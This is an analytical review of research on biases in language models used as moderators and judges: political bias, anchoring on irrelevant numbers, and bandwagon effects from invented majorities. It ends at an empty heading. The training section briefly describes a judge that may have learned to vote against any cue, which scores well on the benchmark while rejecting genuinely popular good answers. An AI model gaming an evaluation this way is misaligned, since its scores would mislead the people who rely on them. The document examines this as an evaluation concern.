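People who call a model politically biased may mean that it has political opinions, that it misreads political texts, or that it applies a rule unequally to the two sides. These claims need different evidence, and any can be true without the others. For example, a human moderator who votes conservative may still treat liberal and conservative posts alike, while a moderator with no political preferences may treat the posts differently because one side's insults are easier for them to recognise.

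To show that a model has political opinions, researchers need to ask it contested questions in many wordings, without a persona, and check whether its answers consistently favour one side. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) reports that 1,800 responses from six models leaned liberal overall. This is weak evidence, because another program classified the responses by ideology, and Chen had checked that program on only twelve paragraphs, all with a clear ideology. Chen also cites a Stanford survey in which more than 10,000 Republicans and Democrats perceived all 24 models they assessed as leaning liberal. The survey is better evidence of how readers perceive the answers, but neither study tested how the models moderate posts.

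Testing whether a model misreads political content requires texts whose political position is known independently. The direction of the errors matters as well as their number, because a model that labels left-wing and right-wing articles as centre at the same rate misreads both sides without favouring either. The results from Kennedy and colleagues are fairly good evidence of misreading if one accepts the AllSides labels.

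Unequal treatment is harder to establish, because a difference in removal rates isn't enough to show it. Suppose left-wing and right-wing users each write 1,000 posts, and 100 of the left-wing posts and 50 of the right-wing posts break a rule. A model catches 80% of the posts that break the rule and wrongly removes 2% of the others. It removes 80 + 18 = 98 left-wing posts and 40 + 19 = 59 right-wing posts. The model removes far more left-wing posts even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

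Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing error rates, if they have labels that both sides would accept. They can also change only the political side in a post, such as by replacing "Democrats" with "Republicans", and see whether the model's verdict changes.

### Evidence for and against unequal treatment

Germani and Spitale's source-label experiment comes closest to the second design. It kept the text constant, changed the stated author and found large differences in some ratings. But the labels gave nationalities rather than parties, and the models rated their agreement instead of applying a rule. The University of Queensland study found that larger models protected their own side's groups from attack, but only after the researchers assigned them a political persona.

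Other results that seem to show unequal treatment have more than one possible explanation. Kennedy and colleagues had models write deliberately left-wing or right-wing summaries of 1,000 articles, then used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries. Gemini's labels matched the intended slant for 89% of GPT-5's left-wing summaries but only 61% of its right-wing ones. The figures were 85% and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 95% and 83% for Grok 4. Gemini may be worse at recognising right-wing language, or the other models may have written milder right-wing summaries. Human labels for the same summaries would help to distinguish these explanations.

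Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared the models' ratings of news outlets with surveys of people from different political camps. For American outlets, all three models were closest to centre-left opinion, while the pattern for German outlets was more mixed. The American result could reflect political favouritism, but the models matched the experts better than the public, so they may be closest to the centre-left simply because the experts are.

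Chatterjee's figures for the two parties are the best evidence against unequal treatment, because a more positive tone towards either party shifted each model's labels of an article's leaning by a similar amount. A more positive tone towards the Republican Party moved Llama's labels 0.050 to the right, and a more positive tone towards the Democratic Party moved them 0.051 to the left. For GPT-4o-mini, the shifts were 0.046 and 0.054. The experts' labels were no more symmetrical, at 0.037 and 0.046. Trump is an exception. Tone towards him affected the models' labels more than tone towards any Democrat did, but it affected the experts' labels about as much as tone towards Clinton did.

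This evidence is also indirect, because it concerns how models interpret articles. A model could interpret both sides equally well but still moderate one more strictly. A direct test would give a model one written rule and pairs of posts that differ only in the party they attack. Researchers would need to repeat each prompt to measure chance variation, and to have people from both parties check that the posts in each pair are equally offensive. Some posts would be unsuitable, because changing the party can make a true accusation false.

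## Irrelevant numbers and the anchoring effect

A source label or a persona may be relevant to a judgement, but even an irrelevant number can shift one, in people as well as in language models. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) noted that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. People usually adjust too little, so their estimates stay too close to the starting value. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring, and the starting value is the anchor.

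In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number from 0 to 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than this number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

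The number on a wheel carries no information about the UN, but some studies of language models also use the word "anchor" for informative numbers, such as last week's share price. A good forecaster would consider that price, so an answer that follows it may not be a mistake. The same is true of a percentage presented as other people's votes.

### Measuring anchoring in a model

The basic test is to give a model the same question after a low number, a high number and no number. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. For other questions, they followed the 1974 procedure and first had the model compare the true value with the anchor.

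In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) mainly studied the internal pathways of anchoring, but their behavioural test has an unusually good control. The version without a number has the same slot-machine sentence with a row of Xs in place of the digits, so the extra sentence can't explain a difference between the two versions.

Suppose a model estimates what percentage of readers would find a post hateful, and a researcher repeats each prompt many times.

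| Sentence before the question | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| "The wheel stopped at XX" | 38% |
| "The wheel stopped at 10" | 32% |
| "The wheel stopped at 70" | 50% |

The anchoring index is the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the anchors. Here it is (50 − 32) / (70 − 10) = 18/60 = 0.30. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the average answers were as far apart as the anchors. Some studies use medians instead of means, which gives an index of (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36 for the wheel of fortune.

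The index doesn't show how far each anchor moved the estimate from the answer given without a number. In the example, the high anchor moved it by 12 points and the low one by only 6. The index also depends on the choice of anchors. If the high anchor had been 100 and had produced the same answer of 50%, the index would have been 0.20. Studies can therefore be compared fairly only if their anchors are similar.

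The number of answer options also matters. Owusu and colleagues gave 100 factual questions to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and offered nine possible values for each question. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B moved towards both the low and the high anchor on 66% of the questions. With only two values to choose from, this fell to 2%. A test with very few answer options may therefore miss anchoring that a longer scale would reveal.

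### Experiments with models from 2024 and early 2025

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a game in which people predict things such as share prices and the weather. GPT-4's average anchoring index was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions.

Most of the numbers in this experiment were informative, so the results mainly show how closely the models followed hints. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa the coming Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F by a named person from the game. GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 degrees apart, almost the full 16 degrees between the two predictions. It probably gave a stranger's prediction too much weight, but giving it some weight was reasonable.

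Huang and colleagues tested the two kinds of number separately. They asked 11 models 60 questions preceded by a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and 40 questions with an unrelated number. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of questions on which the number had a clear effect by their criteria.

| Model | Comparison with a number | Unrelated number |
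|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Unrelated numbers mostly did not affect the larger models' answers. The anchoring rates for the small models may be too high, because Huang and colleagues measured how far each answer changed but not whether it moved towards the anchor. If a model's answers are erratic, they can change a lot for other reasons. The significance test removes some of these cases, but adding any sentence to the prompt could still have shifted the answers consistently.

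### Shifts in answer probabilities

A written answer shows only one of the values a model might have given. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) instead calculated the probability that each of six open models assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, and used these probabilities to compute the model's average answer. The five questions asked for the share of UN members that are, for example, Asian or French-speaking. Each question had two pairs of anchors, and the anchors in each pair were 55 points apart.

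The table gives the change in the average answer, in percentage points, when the high anchor replaced the low one. The last column is the anchoring index, which is the mean change divided by 55.

| Model | Mean change | Smallest | Largest | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 0.13 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 13.2 | 29.2 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 11.6 | 35.7 | 0.44 |
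| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | −5.9 | 53.3 | 0.41 |

The average answer rose in 58 of the 60 comparisons. Both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B, whose answers were erratic.

Valencia-Clavijo reports a typical shift of 7.17 points for the anchors 10 and 65, well below the 20 points that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. The 7.17 figure understates how much the models' answers moved, as the average change per question with these anchors was about 14 points. It is based on the difference between each model's median of five answers after the low anchor and its median after the high one, which can hide large changes on individual questions. Llama-2-7B's changes ranged from −6 to +46 points, but its medians differed by only 5.

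Valencia-Clavijo sensibly left the original question about African countries out of the totals, because the models may have read about the experiment in training. On that question, Llama-2-7B's average answer was 0.1% with an anchor of 10 and 63% with an anchor of 65, a larger gap than the one between the anchors.

All six models date from early 2024 or earlier, and none had the instruction training that chat models receive. The results show that learning to predict text can be enough to produce anchoring, but they are little guide to how strong the effect is in the models of late 2026.

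### Thinking budgets and anchoring

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps, often called thinking, before they answer, and a user can request a limit on how many tokens they use for it. Psychologists usually attribute anchoring in people to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. If the same is true of models, a higher limit should weaken anchoring.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this prediction in October 2026 with 30 scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Every scenario had two versions with the same relevant facts, and one added something that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan sent each prompt ten times at each budget, for a total of 12,350 calls.

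The seven models came from four families. They were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, each with and without thinking; DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3; and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with thinking switched on or off. The requested budgets were 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

Kraishan scored each bias by dividing the difference between the mean answers to the two versions by the length of the scale. If the mean answer on an 11-option scale goes from option 5.0 to option 6.6, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16. A positive score means that the answers shifted in the same direction as people's usually do. Unlike an anchoring index, the score does not take into account the distance between two anchors.

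| Bias | Usual effect in people | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
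| Escalation of commitment | People stick with a failing plan they have invested in | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more likely | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Anchoring was the only bias that had the same direction in the models as in humans. All seven models showed it, with scores from 0.11 to 0.20. The average score of 0.163 corresponds to about one and a half steps on the 11-option scale. After correction for testing six biases, only anchoring (p = .037) and the reversed framing effect (p = .010) were statistically significant.

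Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring or any of the other five biases. Across all six, the reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 further from zero than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157).

The experiment tested a much narrower range of thinking lengths than the budgets suggest. Kraishan recorded how many tokens the models used, and only Claude's use rose clearly with the budget. It still averaged only 620 tokens when allowed 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every budget above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the budgets and averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens, even when asked for no thinking. The results therefore cannot show what happens when a model reasons for many thousands of tokens.

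The evidence on anchoring is also thin, because only five scenarios tested it. With so few, a moderate benefit from reasoning could easily go unnoticed. Qwen3 with thinking had the lowest anchoring score and Claude without thinking had the highest, which would fit a small benefit, but these are only two of the seven models.

Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in their two reasoning models, but these were also among the largest they tested, so size or knowledge could explain the result. Kraishan's comparisons within a model family are a better test of reasoning. The two studies also used different kinds of question. Reasoning may help a model recall how many fjords Norway has, but a management decision has no stored answer.

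### Knowledge and confidence

A model's knowledge can greatly affect how strongly it anchors. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially repeated the anchor. Naming the experiment in the prompt did not weaken the effect.

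The second result may not be a bias, since the number in the prompt is the only available information about an invented quantity and using it is arguably rational. The comparison with people is more informative. Even when people know something about a subject, an anchor moves their estimates partway towards it, whereas gpt-oss-120B either ignored the number or adopted it.

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026), however, Owusu and Feldman found that a model's confidence predicts its resistance to anchoring better than its accuracy does. They report that a model can resist an anchor when it is confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate.

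Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose an anchor halves the odds of a model's preferred answer against the alternative. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.90 starts with odds of 9 to 1. The anchor reduces these to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82, and the answer stays the same. A model that starts at 0.55 drops to 0.38 and switches. The calculation is the same whether or not the original answer was correct. This fits the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, in which other cues had most of their effect on close calls.

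The decision model Jev also shows how much confidence can vary with the task. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev answered nine trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, 500 times each. It was right every time, with an average confidence above 85% on every question. The researchers then told it the sum of two dice and asked it about a shoplifting case. Its mean confidence was highest after a 7, at 17.6%, and was 0.8% after a 12, although the dice should not have affected it. Owusu and Feldman's finding gives reason to expect anchoring in a task like sentencing, but a change in confidence does not establish it. Anchoring would require the shoplifter's sentence to move towards the number.

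Moderating a post is more like the sentencing task than like answering trivia questions, because the model has no recorded fact to retrieve. Resistance to anchors on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would ignore an irrelevant number when it judges a borderline post.

### Asking the model to think again or ignore the number

None of the remedies that researchers have tried removes anchoring in general, and the most obvious ones hardly work. Lou and Sun tested four on the 12 questions in which the hint was somebody's prediction. They asked the models to reason step by step, to write down general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on a first answer and correct it.

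The table shows how much of the gap between the low and the high prediction reappeared in the models' mean answers, averaged over the 12 questions. As with the anchoring index, a value of 1 means that the whole gap reappeared.

| Remedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
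| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Only reflection in GPT-4 lowered the figure, and by a negligible amount. Telling the models to ignore the prediction failed even though the instruction identified exactly which part of the prompt to disregard. These are old models, and the hints were partly informative, so newer models might follow the instruction better. The result is still a reason not to rely on such an instruction without testing it.

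Huang and colleagues tried other remedies on two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully, asking them to try again and giving them background knowledge did not reduce the overall share of affected questions in either model. Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations lowered the share slightly, from 34.7% to 33.3% in Llama and from 40.0% to 37.0% in Qwen.

Their most successful method had the model set out a standard for judging the answer before it gave one. On comparison questions, this reduced the share with a clear effect from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. But on questions with an unrelated number, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen. The method seems to help a model weigh a number that might be relevant, but shows no sign of helping with one that clearly isn't.

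### Showing a low and a high number together

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. On 8 of the 12 questions, its answer came very close to the one it gave without any prediction. For the temperature in Ottawa, it answered 68.5°F on average with both predictions and 68°F with neither.

In all eight cases, one prediction was above the answer GPT-4 gave without predictions and the other was below it. The midpoint of 60°F and 76°F is 68°F, so the model could have reached that answer just by averaging the two. On the other four questions, the answers were still far off. One went from 16 without a prediction to 22 with both. The method therefore works if the two numbers lie on either side of a good answer, but a user would already need a fair idea of the answer to be sure that they do.

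### Restating the number

Kraishan added one instruction to the anchoring scenarios, telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before it answered. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models.

The average score fell by only 0.015, roughly a tenth of the original 0.163. The drop was not statistically significant (p = .057), but five scenarios were unlikely to give a clear result. If the instruction had no effect, the probability that all five scores would move in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so even that result would miss the usual .05 threshold on a simple count of directions. The instruction is easy to add and worth a larger test, but a reduction of this size would leave most of the anchoring in place.

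### Asking for several estimates

Another idea comes from research on people, where the average of several guesses is sometimes more accurate than a single guess. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), Jhang asked models for five estimates and a weight for each on 50 factual questions, then calculated the weighted average. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed them either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. Jhang calculated the index on a logarithmic scale, on which both anchors are equally far from the truth.

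The method had opposite effects on two open models. With numbers from the random generator, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Qwen3-8B had almost repeated the random numbers when it gave a single estimate, so it had far more room to improve. Jhang had not planned a formal test of either change in advance. A planned test of the effect of asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 for several estimates found no significant change.

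For single estimates, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both had a small average index. This is encouraging, but a preliminary check had suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash already had the answers to many such questions, so Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. Testing with questions that have no known answer would better measure how susceptible the newest models are.

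In a later exploratory test, Jhang also changed the answer scale. When GPT-4o-mini gave several estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the difference between its answers after high and low anchors shrank from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The test had only four problems in each condition, so the idea needs more testing before it is used.

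## Claimed vote shares and majority opinion

A statement that 75% of annotators called a post hateful could be real evidence, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, because it reports how other people answered the question the model has to answer. But researchers invented the votes in the main experiments on the subject, so the results show how readily a model's answers follow an unsupported claim about what others think.

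### Invented votes on hateful posts

In the numerical experiment of "Hate Personified", Masud and colleagues put a sentence before each HateXplain post with a stated percentage of annotators who had labelled it hateful or non-hateful. They used five percentages, from 0 to 100%, and gave every post in a run the same one, whatever the post contained.

The researchers then measured how well each model's labels agreed across different vote shares. In both FlanT5-XXL and GPT-3.5, agreement fell as the shares moved further apart. For example, labels given with a share of 25% agreed more with those given with 50% than with those given with 100%. Masud and colleagues conclude that the models understand relative percentages but tend to give them more weight than the content of the post.

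The pattern of agreement supports only the first part of this conclusion. A model that gave the votes the right weight would produce the same pattern, because 75% is closer to 100% than 25% is.

The shares of posts labelled hateful in the researchers' temperature check are more informative, because they show which way the labels moved. FlanT5-XXL labelled 56% of posts hateful with the base prompt, compared with 43% in the dataset's own labels. The table shows FlanT5-XXL's share with each claimed vote. Each row pairs two statements that mean the same thing if every annotator chose one of the two labels.

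| Annotators who called the post hateful | Prompt gives the "hateful" share | Prompt gives the "non-hateful" share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 11% |
| A quarter | 67% | 44.3% |
| Half | 72% | 57% |
| Three quarters | 79% | 56% |
| All | 81% | 77% |

The votes had a large effect, since the share of posts labelled hateful ranged from 11 to 81%. But FlanT5-XXL did not always follow the majority. When the prompt stated that 0% of annotators had called the post hateful, the model still labelled 44.5% of posts hateful. When the figure was 25%, a minority, it labelled more posts hateful than it did without any votes.

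The hate-label share also varied with wording. For a claimed vote that was evenly split, it was 72% when the sentence contained the word "hateful" and 57% when it contained "non-hateful". The word "hateful" may have raised the share regardless of the number that came with it.

The number of people said to hold a verdict seems to have had little effect. In the persona experiment, one annotator's verdict of "non-hateful" lowered FlanT5-XXL's hate-label share to 4% or less. A unanimous vote, tested in a separate experiment, lowered it only to 11%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different posts and temperature settings.

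### Why "anchoring" is the wrong name

Masud and colleagues call the effect anchoring bias, which they define as relying too heavily on a piece of information, relevant or not. That definition is broad enough to cover almost any cue.

The results for FlanT5-XXL don't fit the narrower sense of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards itself. The model labelled 81% of posts hateful when told that 100% of annotators had called them hateful, and 11% when told that 100% had called them non-hateful. The number was the same in both wordings, so the difference came from what the number counted. The model also had to answer yes or no, so it gave no numerical estimate that an anchor could shift.

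"Claimed majority" is a better name when the share is above half, and the resulting shift is usually called "bandwagon bias". A real vote can deserve some weight, so whether the shift is a mistake depends partly on whether the vote was real or only claimed.

HateXplain is an extreme case because the correct label for each post is the majority verdict of the dataset's annotators. If the vote shares had been those annotators' real votes, a 75% share for "hateful" would have determined the correct label. FlanT5-XXL had no information showing that the votes were invented. Its response to a claimed 25% share is harder to defend, because it chose "hateful" more often even though the claimed vote was against that label.

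An experiment could separate anchoring from the effect of a claimed opinion by telling the model that a post is number 75 in a queue, that 75% of annotators called it hateful, or that 75% called it harmless. A shift in the model's judgement after the queue number would suggest anchoring, though the experiment would need other queue numbers to rule out an effect of adding any sentence. A difference between its judgements after the two vote shares would show a response to the claimed opinion.

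### Majorities in favour of the worse answer

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested how claimed majorities affect model judges. They used 439 questions on subjects from programming to role play, each with two answers, one of which a public dataset had already marked as better. After the answers, they added a sentence stating that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people believed the worse one was better. Using all four percentages with each question gave 1,756 prompts per judge. The judges' instruction listed influences to ignore but did not include popularity.

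Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, changed about 10% of its verdicts when the prompt contained a claimed majority and about 4% when the researchers repeated the original prompt, so its excess was 6 changes per 100 verdicts.

The table gives the excess for all 15 judges. The net shift is the percentage-point increase in the share of verdicts for the answer with the claimed majority. The last column gives the excess for the control sentence about a software engineer.

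| Judge | Excess per 100 verdicts | 95% interval | Net shift towards the majority | Excess for the control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language models of 2024** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 11 to 18 | +17 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Language models of 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 0 to 2 | +1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 4 to 9 | +8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 4 to 7 | +7 | 2 |
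| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 3 to 9 | +9 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 | +5 | 2 |
| **Decision models** | | | | |
| Jev | 20 | 16 to 24 | +22 | 3 |
| Kev 4B | 19 | 16 to 22 | +18 | 5 |
| Tev1 4B | 4 | 3 to 6 | +4 | 5 |
| Solar Decide | 3 | 0 to 6 | +6 | 3 |
| D1 | 7 | 5 to 9 | +5 | 5 |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 | 22 to 30 | +26 | 2 |
| Clef | 27 | 23 to 31 | +27 | 2 |
| Clef Flash | 12 | 9 to 15 | +12 | 5 |

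The researchers classed a model as biased if its whole interval lay above 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo met this criterion, but none of the five language models from 2026 did. GPT-4o's small excess doesn't show that it followed the majority, because its changes in the two directions cancelled out.

The rule makes the newest language models look slightly more resistant than they are. Four of the five moved towards the majority by 5 to 9 points, while the fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, hardly reacted. In each of the four, the net shift is larger than the excess, probably because random changes can hide part of the excess but largely cancel out in the net shift, since they go in both directions.

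One question in the test was "How far are you from Paris?" The better answer explained that an AI has no physical location, and the worse one only expressed uncertainty about the distance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better answer despite a claimed 90% majority for the worse one, and explained that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy". Jev also chose the better answer, with a probability of 0.93.

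Claude's principle suits factual questions but suits role-play replies less well, because their quality depends partly on what people like. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. A real 90% majority would sometimes be a good reason to change a verdict, so the test measures misplaced trust only because the majorities were invented.

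### Why decision models may be more susceptible

Claimed majorities biased five of the eight decision models: Jev, Kev, Perplexity Decider, Clef and Clef Flash. The other three changed about as many verdicts after a claimed majority as after the control sentence, so there is little sign that the majority itself influenced them much.

Clef and Perplexity Decider are both built on Qwen3.8-27B. Their excesses were 27 and 26, compared with 6 for Qwen itself, so most of the effect must have been added in the step from language model to decision model. The cause could be the additional training, the different form of the request or the way the verdict is read from the model. It could also be that the decision models don't write an explanation, since a language model that has to compare the answers in writing can dismiss the claim before it decides. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

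The form of the request can make a large difference. In the main test, the claimed majority was in the same block of text as the two answers, and Clef changed 27% of its verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues put the question, each answer and the claim into separate fields, Clef changed only 7%. Separate fields are not a general remedy, however. With them, Perplexity Decider still changed 20% of its verdicts, Tev1's rate rose from 4% to 9%, and seven of the eight decision models were biased.

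### Larger majorities

Larger claimed majorities changed more verdicts. The median decision model changed 13% of its verdicts at a claimed majority of 60% and 20% at 90%, and all eight decision models changed more at 90% than at 60%. For the language models of 2026, the median rose from 7% to 11%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 14% to 25%, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

These figures include changes that any added sentence might cause. The median decision model changed about 5% of its verdicts after the control sentence. Subtracting that 5% leaves roughly 8% of verdicts changed for a majority of 60% and 15% for one of 90%. The effect therefore grew with the size of the majority, but even a 60% majority had about half the effect of a 90% one.

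### Close calls and calibration

Uncertain verdicts were generally the easiest to change. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds that a decision model's verdict would flip (odds ratio 0.47), and this relationship was similar for every model. The estimate pools many kinds of cue, and Lukassen and colleagues do not give a separate one for claimed majorities.

Decision models and 2026 language models also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When a claimed majority changed the verdict of one kind of judge, a judge of the other kind changed its verdict on the same prompt 21% of the time, compared with 12% on other prompts. Verdicts on some pairs of answers are therefore easier to change whichever judge compares them, but a second judge would still keep its verdict most of the time.

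Good calibration did not protect a judge from the influence of claimed majorities. A well-calibrated judge is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, for example on 80% of the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the original prompts, Perplexity Decider and D1 both had an error of about 0.07, the lowest of the eight models, but their excesses with claimed majorities were 26 and 7, respectively. Solar Decide had the highest error, 0.25, and the lowest excess, though its excess is uncertain because it also changed about a tenth of its verdicts when given the same prompts again. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between calibration error and this excess is only about −0.24.

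Good calibration gives little reason to expect that a judge will resist misleading claims about majority opinion. Researchers measure calibration on prompts without such claims, so a judge's confidence can match its accuracy on those prompts even if a false statement about what other people think would change its judgement.

### JudgeBiasBench

Training is a more direct way to make judges resist claims about majority opinion. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of twelve biases, and a training method. For the bandwagon test, they took 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared and added a statement that most people preferred the worse answer. They then measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong.

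This share was 43.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, far above its excess of 15 in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies count. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better answer in only about 56% of Lukassen and colleagues' original pairs, and a claimed majority of 90% changed 25% of all its verdicts. If nearly all of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the share of correct verdicts lost would be about 25/56, or 45%.

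Among the 2025 models, the share was 8.8% for o4-mini, 15.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 19.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.6% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. All four chose the better answer in 72 to 74% of the original pairs, so accuracy on ordinary prompts is a weak indicator of resistance to a claimed majority.

Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the original prompts, so some of these lost verdicts may be due to chance. Random changes should turn about as many wrong verdicts into correct ones as the reverse. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, a net loss of only 93 out of 4,504. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, a difference that chance cannot explain.

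### Training with misleading majorities

The training method exposes a judge to misleading cues and rewards it for choosing the better answer anyway. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on explanations by GPT-4o, with 100 examples for each bias. They then used reinforcement learning. The judge wrote several judgements of each pair, earning 1 point for a correct verdict and losing half a point for a badly formatted reply. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way without the misleading cues.

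The table pools results for all twelve biases, so the effect on claimed majorities alone could be larger or smaller. JudgeBench and RM-Bench are general tests of how well a judge matches reference preferences. All figures are percentages.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct verdicts turned wrong | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
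| Training without cues | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Training with cues | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

The share of correct verdicts turned wrong fell by 16 points after training with cues. Ordinary training alone would have lowered it by about 6. The judge trained with cues did better on the general tests than before any training, but slightly worse than after training without cues. Adding more misleading examples did not help. With as many misleading pairs as ordinary ones, the share of correct verdicts turned wrong was 11.9%, and agreement on RMB, another general test, was 53.2% instead of 60.7%.

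A more serious concern is that the judge may have learned that a cue marks the worse answer. After training with cues, it was more accurate on prompts with a misleading cue than on the original ones (77.4% against 72.1%). A judge that had merely learned to ignore the cues should score about the same on both. The pattern would be easy to learn for claimed majorities, because the majority in the training examples always preferred the worse answer. Such a judge would do well on the benchmark but reject good answers that really are popular.

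To check whether a judge is voting against the majority, researchers could add majorities that support the better answer and see whether accuracy falls. Training with majorities on either side should also remove the incentive to vote against them.

### Whether explicit reasoning helps

Some evidence suggests that claimed majorities sway model judges less if the models reason first. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with and without its thinking mode. They added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers to 1,000 examples from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs. The model's verdicts stayed consistent in 86.6% of cases without thinking and 91.8% with it. The gain was largest on reasoning tasks, at 11 points, and smallest on ordinary chat, at about 1 point.

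Thinking seems to have made the verdicts steadier in general, so most of this improvement probably has nothing to do with majorities. Jayarao and colleagues also tested an irrelevant sentence about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. With that sentence, consistency was 89.2% without thinking and 93.8% with it. The claimed majority lowered consistency more than the irrelevant sentence did, by 2.6 points without thinking and 2.0 points with it. One likely reason for the steadier verdicts is that thinking greatly improved the model's accuracy on difficult pairs, which would leave fewer close calls that a cue could change.

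Zhou and colleagues also attribute the lower bias of models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to their reasoning, but these models differ from the others in size and training too. The evidence favours letting a judge reason, mainly because reasoning improves its judgements. It does not show that reasoning specifically makes a judge more likely to discount a false majority.

### From pairs of answers to hateful posts

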